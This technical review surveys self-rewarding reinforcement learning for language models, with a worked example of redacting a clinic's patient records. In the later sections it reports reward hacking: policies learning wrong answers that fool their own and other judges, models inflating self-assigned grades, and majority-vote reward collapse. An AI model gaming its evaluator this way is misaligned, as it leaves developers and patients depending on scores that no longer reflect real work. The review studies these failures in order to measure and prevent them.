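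A majority vote sets the decision threshold at 50%, but the threshold should be about 2% when a missed error is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the share of votes is a fair estimate of the probability that a span needs masking, one vote in eight for masking should be enough to mask it. Even eight out of eight votes for leaving a span in would be weak evidence that it is safe, because a policy that masks the span 3% of the time will produce that result in 78% of cases.

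**Confidence.** This reward needs only one output and the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) while writing it. One common version is the average log-probability,

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which approaches zero from below as the model becomes more certain. A redactor that masks the patient number in 3 of 100 attempts gives leaving it in a log-probability of −0.03 and masking it −3.5. The reward thus favors whatever the policy already tends to do. It is probably also a blunt signal for redaction, because most of the output is copied text that a model reproduces with near-certainty, and the few tokens that matter hardly move the average.

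He and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that training on majority votes makes the policy converge on the answer it initially favored, and they extend the analysis to confidence rewards. Their analysis does not cover judging prompts like those Yuan and colleagues used.

With a **judging prompt**, the reward comes from a judge's score, its yes-or-no answer, or its choice between two outputs. For a redaction, the developer would prompt the judge to look for misses and false alarms. Of the three reward sources, only this one lets the developer say in words what counts as sensitive and how bad a miss is.

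*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the heading "LLM-as-a-Judge Self-Reward" for a reward that is the log-probability of the answer. In this report's terms, that is a confidence reward, so results about it don't necessarily apply to rewards from prompting a model to judge answers.

### A frozen copy as the judge

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler arrangement, called RLSR. The judge is a fixed copy of the original model. It receives the question and the final answer, but not the accompanying explanation, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". GRPO then trains the policy on these verdicts.

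The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With the best of four judging prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B improved by roughly 20%, about the same as with an exact checker. With the other three prompts, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted. The researchers had repeatedly revised the best prompt to make the judge accept fewer wrong answers, so its success depended heavily on having an exact checker to compare against.

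On simple integrals, the judge wrongly passed about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly failed about 10% of right ones, yet the policy kept improving. This makes sense if the errors are spread evenly. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still pushes in the right direction. (Some of the apparent wrong passes were correct answers in a format that the exact checker couldn't read.)

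An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly. Suppose a redaction judge misses 10% of leaks. If the misses are random, masking still raises the expected reward for every kind of item. If the judge instead misses every leaked patient number and catches every other leak, masking patient numbers earns the policy no extra reward.

The model then wrote its own practice problems as well. It scored 43% on qualifying problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, slightly above GPT-4o's 42%. The paper reports this as an 8% improvement. In another run, GPT-4o judged a different policy that already outperformed it on these problems, and that policy's score rose from 50% to 67%.

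A weaker model can supervise a stronger one here because checking an integral is much easier than finding it. This advantage is smaller for redaction. A judge, like the analysts at HHS, can check each removed span individually, but to find missed spans it has to search the whole text, which is nearly the same task as redacting it.

### Pairwise comparisons and consistent judging

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) presented Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning (SERL) at the AAAI conference. SERL uses no human-labeled seed data and trains the judge along with the policy. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B writes four answers and compares every pair four times. The two answers swap places in half of the comparisons because judges tend to favor one position. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, with adjustments that discard pairs of very different lengths and favor the shorter winner.

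The judge's reward depends on consistency. A judgment earns +1 if it prefers the answer with the higher overall win rate, and −1 if it prefers the one with the lower win rate. Both rewards update the same model at every step.

| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues' method without seed data | 51.3% |
| SERL without the reward for judging | 54.5% |
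| SERL | 59.9% |

The trained model also beat the original in about 62% of comparisons on both news summaries and story writing, as judged by GPT-4o. Removing the reward for judging eliminates most of the gain on AlpacaEval, which suggests that more consistent judgments make a better training signal when quality is subjective.

Consistency is less reassuring for redaction, because a judge that always treats patient numbers as harmless ranks C above A, B and D every time and receives the full consistency reward. The reward would discourage it from occasionally treating the number as harmful, because that verdict would contradict the overall ranking.

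### Self-critique in larger systems

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, used self-critique to train its flagship model, K2. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 compares pairs of its own responses against written rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. K2 first learned from preference data how to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the judge with K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers, so that its subjective judgments stay grounded in objective results.

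The report doesn't isolate how much self-critique contributed to this method's results, but anchoring the judge would also apply to redaction. A developer could plant invented patient numbers and names in synthetic documents, where the correct redaction is known, and use these to keep correcting the judge. It's unclear whether this would help with sensitive items that nobody thought to plant.

Smaller studies have extended self-judging to open-ended questions by using rubrics. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) replaced a separate reward model with the policy and reported better results on hard tasks, but tested this only on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy of 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well on four medical, scientific and research benchmarks when it judged itself as when models of up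 to 30 billion parameters judged it. This is encouraging for a clinic that wants to keep everything on its own machines, but it could also mean that these benchmarks don't reward the kind of careful judging that a larger model would do better.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the model write its own rubric before answering. The model earns part of its reward by meeting that rubric, and the paper warns that it could write trivial criteria to do so. For example, a redactor could write "mask the patient's name" as its only criterion and earn all of that part of the reward with the patient number still visible. The method therefore combines this reward with one based on an outside rubric.

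### Frozen and moving judges

The systems differ in whether the judge changes during training.

| Study | Judge | When the judge changes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | the policy | between rounds | general requests |
| Wang and colleagues | the policy's log-probabilities | between rounds | science, commonsense, mathematics |
| Simonds and colleagues | a copy of the original policy, or GPT-4o | never | number puzzles, integrals |
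| Ou and colleagues | the policy | at every step | summaries, stories, general requests |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | the policy, anchored by checkable tasks | throughout training | writing and other open-ended requests |

A judge that is updated during training can improve along with the policy, as it did slightly for Yuan and colleagues. Simonds and colleagues suspected that their frozen judge was why performance on integrals eventually plateaued. But updating the judge also makes it harder to test. If a clinic measures how often the judge fails to flag a leaked name, that figure describes the judge only until the next update.

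Freezing the judge solves only part of this. In the simple integration experiment, the rate of wrong passes rose gradually even with a frozen judge, as the policy changed and submitted different wrong answers. A clinic that froze its judge would therefore still have to keep measuring wrong passes on the policy's current outputs.

A frozen self-judge is still a common baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes one adapted from Yuan and colleagues, in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B checks whether an answer is correct. The answer receives a reward of 1 if the judge outputs "Yes" and 0 otherwise.

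None of the studies in the table tested redaction or weighted wrong passes differently from wrong fails, and only Simonds and colleagues counted the two errors separately. With a reward of 1 or 0, a wrong pass gives a leaking redaction one point too many, and a wrong fail gives a sound redaction one point too few. Both mistakes therefore count equally unless a developer changes those numbers.

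## Why a model overlooks its own mistakes, and what changes when it answers first

The dangerous errors in redaction are the ones that the redactor makes and its judge also misses. A model might pass its own mistakes because it favors its own outputs, or because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. Using a different model as the judge fixes the first problem but may not help with the second.

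### Do judges favor their own answers?

Several studies have found *self-preference*, meaning that a model acting as a judge picks its own answers more often than their quality justifies. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often are better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favor their own answers over others of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty then judged pairs of equal answers that included its own, in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The baseline was how often a judge chose a designated answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own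 answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral.

The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, though it is meant to. Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so a preference for long answers cancels out in the baseline, but not when the judge's own answers are long. Some of the measured self-preference may therefore be a preference for a style that the judge also writes in.

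In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that the questions a judge gets wrong are probably hard for it, so it might misjudge anyone's answers to them. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's support fell. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

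The remainder is large for some models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 65%, 23 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 did the reverse when judging news summaries, giving its own inferior summaries about 20 points less.

For a clinic, the 65% matters more than the 23 points. A judge that passes a leaked patient number does the same harm whether the number was hard to recognize or the judge favored its own work. But the cause affects the remedy, because if difficulty explains most wrong passes, a judge from another company may well pass the same leaks.

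Some precautions take little extra effort. Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models, although most of that came from LongCat's 70% reduction. Asking the judge to reason first was less reliable. It sometimes increased the bias in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Roytburg and colleagues also got inconsistent results.

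Developers can also avoid telling the judge who wrote the output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models select story elements from a fixed list. Without labels, and after controls for quality and severity, the eight judges that used the scale properly showed no overall self-preference. Judges rated a selection about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt described it as "your own" and 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", regardless of who had made it.

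Earlier verdicts have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that seven of eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included a low earlier score. When GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that a classifier had mislabeled, it corrected 21.6% without seeing the old label and 11.3% with it. Warnings to ignore the old information worked in one experiment and failed in another, so the simplest safeguard is to leave it out. In redaction, that means hiding the redactor's labels and confidence from the judge.

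### When the judge misses the same items

None of these precautions helps a judge recognize an item that it doesn't know is sensitive. Suppose a set of files contains 1,000 sensitive items and the redactor misses 50 of them. One judge detects 90% of sensitive items, whether or not the redactor found them. Another detects all 950 items that the redactor found, but only 10 of the 50 that the redactor missed.

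| Judge | Recall on all 1,000 items | Recall on the 50 misses | Items still exposed | Cost at a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 | 5,000 |
| Independent of the redactor | 90% | 90% | 5 | 500 |
| Shares its blind spot | 96% | 20% | 40 | 4,000 |

The judge with the higher overall recall leaves eight times as many items exposed. If the redactor misses $m$ items and the judge catches a share $c$ of those, $m(1-c)$ remain exposed. Overall recall is a poor measure of $c$ because the redactor misses only 5% of the sensitive items, so a judge that caught none of those could still have 95% recall.

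Research on shared errors suggests that $c$ will be low when a model checks itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. A self-judge shares both its developer and its architecture with the policy. Using a different type of judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could ambiguous rubrics or disagreement among the human raters.

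The evidence from redaction is mixed. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested three personal-data detectors on deliberately messy text: spaCy, a trained name recognizer; Presidio, which combines fixed patterns with spaCy; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model.

| Recall on messy text | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 95.1% | 95.1% | 77.7% |
| Locations | 45.7% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
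| Social Security numbers | – | 100% | 92.2% |
| Credit card numbers | – | 70.0% | 54.3% |

A pattern matcher would clearly help a language model find Social Security numbers. spaCy and Qwen both look weak on locations, but their recall figures don't show how often they miss the same ones. Both would miss about 29% of locations if their errors were independent, and 53% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Qwen's figures also understate how well it would work for redaction. It mislabeled many credit card numbers as Social Security numbers and sometimes included a city in a longer address. The test counted these as misses, but a redactor would have masked the text anyway.

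A differently built checker helped in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). Language models and human reviewers together found 201 messages with personal data that a system based on Presidio had failed to redact, including 159 with names. A few of the other messages contained ages and dates, which the original system wasn't meant to find. Because humans took part in the review, this is also weaker evidence of what a model could catch alone.

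Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe a deployed system that removes names and race-related details from police reports before California prosecutors decide on charges. GPT-4.1 does the redaction, and the newer GPT-5.5 looks for misses with different prompts. Because the two models might still share blind spots, the researchers had a person review 103 documents and used those labels to correct their estimates. They conclude that 3.3% of narratives with at least 250 words still contain a name or another detail that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. But only 25 of the 103 documents were that long. At a 3.3% failure rate, only about one of those 25 would be expected to contain a failure, so the review provides little evidence about what both models overlook.

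### How training finds the judge's blind spot

The redactor's errors stay the same in these examples, but during training they change, and the policy can move towards whatever errors its judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

The policy had to return its answer and a brief solution in a fixed format, with its usual reasoning turned off. This lowered its accuracy to about 20% and left many wrong answers for training to work on. Each of the two rounds ran as follows:

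1. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct solution. A score of at least 0.5 was a pass.
3. DPO trained the policy to prefer an answer that passed over one that failed on the same question.

Zhou then compared the policy's answers to 1,319 test questions with the known solutions. This check never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward.

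| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passed | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge passed | 65.1% | 90.6% |

(The first two rows after training are averages over three runs. The last row comes from one run.)

The judge already accepted far too many wrong answers before training, with a pass rate 51 points above true accuracy. Training widened this gap to 74 points without making the policy any better at mathematics. In a longer, five-round experiment, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

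The judge here is also the policy, so it might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge the answers given before and after training to a subset of 128 questions. The frozen copy passed 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The answers themselves had therefore become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic.

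A control experiment used the same data and algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The gap barely changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The problem therefore comes from the judge's reward, and DPO can work with a better reward.

### Why more judges didn't help

The misleading answers also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
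|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all pass it | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Requiring all three judges to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. If their errors had been independent, 47% of the wrong answers would have passed all three. These figures come from the run with the mildest effect, and the average over three runs was 65%.

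Zhou explains this by assuming that all the judges respond to the same thing, namely how plausible an answer looks. Let $u_i$ be the share of all wrong answers that judge $i$ passes. If every judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ judges pass a wrong answer}) \ge u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n.$$

The right side is the joint rate we would see if the judges' errors were independent. For example, suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges passes 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then passes 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would pass 12.5% of wrong answers, but in this example they pass 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look convincing, that rises to 73%. Any rule that is more likely to accept an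 answer when more judges pass it, including a majority vote, has the same weakness.

Using the three judges together as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three passed from 41% to 73%. The share passed by a larger Qwen3-14B judge that wasn't part of the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

Choosing outputs by a judge's score can have this effect even without training. In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Choosing the judge's favorite of the 16 instead of a random one widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests hardly changed, from 27% to 29%. A clinic that generates several redactions and keeps the highest-scoring one could run into the same problem.

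### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $u$ the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and $v$ the share of right answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate is

$$p = a(1-v) + (1-a)u.$$

Subtracting the true accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)u - av \;\le\; 1-a.$$

Before training, Qwen3-4B had $a = 0.209$, $u = 0.651$ and $v = 0.036$, which gives the observed gap of 0.507. The upper limit of $1-a$ simply reflects that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it is useful for identifying where inflation can still increase.

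| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 |

On TruthfulQA the judge was slightly too strict, so training did not inflate the pass rate. Inflation was also smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, which initially passed only 13% of its own wrong answers. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none, although only the random seed differed. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe.

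Most redactors are accurate on most documents, so they can appear to be in the safe part of the table even if the judge passes their leaks. A small gap can hide wrong passes, just as a judge's high overall accuracy can. With reasoning on, the judge still passed 54% of wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because wrong answers were rare. If 2% of redacted documents contain a leak and the rest are sound, the gap can't exceed 0.02, even if the judge passes every leak. A clinic should therefore track $u$, the share of leaking documents that the judge passes, instead of the gap.

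### Answering before judging

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if it was unsure, the judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. It worked far better to make the judge write out its own answer first, compare it with the policy's, and pass the policy's answer only if the two matched.

| How Qwen3-4B judged the trained policy's answers | Wrong answers passed |
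|---|---|
| Scored the answer shown | 90.6% |
| Scored it after an instruction to solve the problem first | 71.9% |
| Wrote its own answer first, then required a match | 1.2% |
| Solved the problem without seeing the answer, then required a match | 1.0% |

(The two middle rows come from the subset of 128 questions.)

A Llama-3.1-8B judge passed 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first. In both models, the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time. Zhou concludes that the ordinary judge was anchored to the policy's answer, and that committing to its own answer first removed this bias.

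That is plausible, but the procedure changed more than the order. It also replaced a score with an exact match, so a judge could no longer pass an answer that it had failed to reproduce. Zhou capped the ordinary judge's output at 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems blind in the Gemma experiments could reason and had 2,048 tokens. Part of the improvement could therefore come from having enough room to do the arithmetic. The procedure works either way, but a developer would want to know whether just letting the ordinary judge write more gives some of the same benefit.

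The blind version also worked as a training reward. Across three runs it passed none of about 380 wrong answers, so it never rewarded the policy for a wrong answer. This stopped the judge's verdicts from drifting away from the truth, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

### Why the judge has to be good at the task

When a judge requires a match, it passes a wrong answer only if it produces the same wrong answer itself. For this to happen, the judge's own answer must be wrong, so

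$$u = \Pr(\text{judge's answer matches} \mid \text{policy is wrong}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{judge is wrong} \mid \text{policy is wrong}) = 1-s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's solving accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts the judge's accuracy at 93%, which limits wrong passes to 7%. The observed 1.2% is lower still because two wrong answers to a mathematics problem usually differ. The 71.9% from the instruction to solve first is ten times the limit, which suggests that the answer on display influenced the judge's own solution.

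If $s$ is close to zero, the limit is close to 100% and offers no protection. In the coding experiment, writing a solution first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased it for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.59 to 0.64. Most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong, so they were poor standards for judging other programs. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one. Correct programs can also look very different, so the judge couldn't require an exact match and still had to give a score, which probably explains why a sizable gap remained.

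The mathematics result also depended on an unusually large gap between the judge and the policy. The same 4-billion-parameter model solved about 20% of the problems as a policy and 93% as a judge, largely because the policy wasn't allowed to reason. Most of the policy's errors were therefore on problems that were easy for the judge. A policy allowed to reason would have solved many of these, and its remaining errors would more often be on problems that were also hard for the judge.

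### A redaction judge that lists the items first

Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work, so applying the method to redaction is an untested inference. Redaction is a reasonable candidate, though, because a program can compare lists of items exactly. The procedure might look like this:

1. The judge reads only the original document and lists every item that it considers sensitive.
2. A program searches the redacted document for each listed item.
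3. If it finds one, the redaction fails.
4. The program reports removed items that aren't on the list as possible false alarms.

For the clinic's phone log, the judge might list Dana Whitlock, the birth date, the phone number and the patient number 70931. The program would then reject the output because it contains 70931. An ordinary judge might accept the same line because most of the details are masked and it looks finished. Some text anonymizers train against attacker models, which also have to commit to an answer because they guess personal attributes from the text.

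The limit on wrong passes is less reassuring here than in mathematics. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong usually disagree. But a model can miss a sensitive item only by leaving it off the list, so if the redactor and the judge both miss 70931, they agree. The rate of wrong passes per missed item is therefore $1-s$, whereas in mathematics it was well below $1-s$. Here $s$ is the share of the redactor's misses that the judge catches, which was called $c$ in the earlier example.

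Anyone who used the overall recall of the 96%-recall judge as $s$ would expect it to pass 4% of the redactor's misses, but it actually passes 80%. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. The inequality still holds, but the correct value of $s$ is lower.

### Is that good enough at a high cost ratio?

If the judge catches a fraction $c$ of the items that the redactor missed, each missed item has an expected cost of $R(1-c)$ false alarms after the check, where $R$ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For this to be no more than the cost of one false alarm, the judge has to catch at least $1-1/R$ of the misses, which is 99% when $R$ is 100.

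| Share of the redactor's misses that the judge catches | Expected cost per missed item at a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80 |
| 77% | 23 |
| 93% | 7 |
| 99% | 1 |

Published recall figures are well short of 99%. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test of personal-data detection, GPT-4.1 found 74% of the most sensitive items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Suppose Claude redacted text containing 1,000 such items, and GPT-4.1 checked its work by first listing the items itself. At these rates, Claude would miss 230. If the two models' errors were independent, both would miss about 60. If GPT-4.1 caught only 20% of Claude's misses, both would miss 184. Newer models may do better overall, but they would also have to do better on the items the redactor misses.

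A check can still be worthwhile below 99%. In this example, GPT-4.1 would save 17,000 units with independent errors and 4,600 with the large overlap, before counting any false alarms it added. Because catching a miss counts as much as avoiding 100 needless removals, the judge should also list items that are only slightly likely to be sensitive. That would raise its recall, perhaps by a lot if the redactor had used a threshold of 50%. A clinic could raise recall further by letting the judge reason at greater length than the redactor could, or by adding a pattern matcher's output to the judge's list.

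Having the judge answer first doesn't help if it treats patient numbers as harmless. Its list would omit 70931, and the program would then report a false alarm if a redactor masked the number. Training would therefore reward leaving the number in, as it would with an ordinary judge that made the same mistake.

Comparing the two models' lists can't reveal an item that both left out. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds the same problem with checks that look for contradictions between models. Shared errors that are internally consistent produce no contradictions, so the level of agreement can't give a reliable upper bound on them. To estimate $c$, the clinic needs people to search the original documents for items that both models missed.

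## How a self-given reward rises while performance stalls or falls

Zhou's mathematics policy learned to get higher scores from its judge without getting better at mathematics. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. It can end in *reward collapse*, in which the self-given reward nears its maximum or stops distinguishing between outputs while true performance stalls or falls. Collapse can happen because the policy gives itself higher grades, because it settles on whatever answer it already favored, or because the errors in its reward increasingly favor bad work, and each cause needs a different remedy.

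### Grade inflation

In the simplest case, a model writes an answer, grades it, and receives that grade as its reward. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

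| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | the true score |
| Honest | yes | the true score |
| Self-grade | yes | the model's own grade |

The honest and self-grade conditions use the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

A short argument predicts the outcome. Suppose honest work earns at most $r$ per round, with $r$ below 1, while a grade of 1 is always available. If the model discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round, writing 1 every time is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any strategy can earn. Working honestly for one round and then doing whatever pays best is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

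$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0,$$

so inflating the grade always pays better, whatever the text looks like. The argument doesn't show that training will actually find this strategy.

In the experiment, Llama's self-given reward on summarization rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05, compared with a true score of 0.20 in the control condition. The reward no longer depended on the summary, so training did nothing to preserve the summary's quality. A model can inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it got 75% of arithmetic problems right.

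Inflation was smaller on clear-cut tasks. The average self-grade exceeded the average true score by about 0.92 on summarization but 0.20 on film reviews. In the honest condition, the gap was still 0.55 on summarization and near zero or negative on the other tasks. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but some of it is probably due to a difference in scale between the self-grade and the true score. The true score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score far below 1. The 0.37 increase in the summarization gap over the honest condition is better evidence of inflation.

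A developer can remove this direct incentive by not training the model on the grades it writes. Yuan and colleagues do this by applying DPO only to the answers. But the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, so training on the answers can still change how the model grades.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how a model's errors in judging its own answers affect its training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer requests safely, with GPT-5 as the reference judge. Initially, the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. When the researchers deliberately reversed enough correct verdicts to lower agreement to 80.6%, quality improved by only 0.3 points. At 72.1% agreement,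 it fell by 13.3 points.

Almost all of that loss came after the first update, and only when the judge changed along with the policy:

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Further loss by round 3, changing judge | Further loss by round 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

This is a good reason to freeze the judge, although a policy can still learn to make mistakes that a frozen judge accepts. An agreement level of 80% isn't safe for redaction either. Zhu and colleagues found that the turning point depends on the model and the task, and where leaks are rare, a judge can have high overall agreement and still pass outputs that contain them.

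### Agreement on wrong answers

A policy can raise a majority-vote reward by giving the same answer more often, even though there is no grade to inflate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using 32 solutions for each vote.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose at first, roughly doubling at its peak with each of the three training sets. With two of them, it matched the accuracy from training on the true answers. With DAPO, a difficult set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the self-given reward jumped. The model was now writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy earns the highest possible reward because it guarantees a unanimous vote.

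The equivalent in redaction would be to return every document unchanged. All samples would agree on every span and receive the full reward. This would also be harder to notice than in mathematics, because the redactor would still be right about 95% of spans if 5% were sensitive.

#### Why training reinforces the first preference

He and colleagues explain the early part of this process with a short calculation. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If $p$ is the current probability of the majority answer, the policy that maximizes the vote reward minus this penalty gives that answer a new probability $p'$, where

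$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a redactor leaves patient numbers in the text 75% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. Three full rounds would raise this to 89%, then 96%, then 98%. A real update moves only part of the way to the target, but a typical $\beta$ is far smaller than 1, which makes the target more extreme. As long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes progress, its probability approaches 100% whether or not it is correct, because the formula doesn't include correctness.

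He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. After training, the model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model mostly became more confident in the answer it already had.

They then varied four training settings across five kinds of self-given reward. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on raw probability tended to produce very short outputs, while rewards for low entropy (low uncertainty about the next token) often produced repetitive padding. The decline can come much sooner. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), accuracy under one confidence reward peaked at about 73% within 30 steps and ended between 0% and 15%, depending on how many responses the researchers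 discarded at random.

#### Why more training problems can make it worse

In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but training on 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more detailed explanation. Imagine $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$. If the policy samples three answers per vote, the average change per update is

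$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first answer, $\eta$ is the step size, $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the problems depend on shared parameters. The first term pushes each problem toward its own majority answer, and it shrinks as the number of problems grows. The second pushes all problems in the same direction and doesn't shrink. With few problems, each settles on its own answer before the shared push matters. With many, the shared push can build up until every problem has the same answer.

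Ding tested this on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. In the simplified model, collapse never happens if the policy starts confident enough, but Ding cautions that this guarantee doesn't carry over to real networks.

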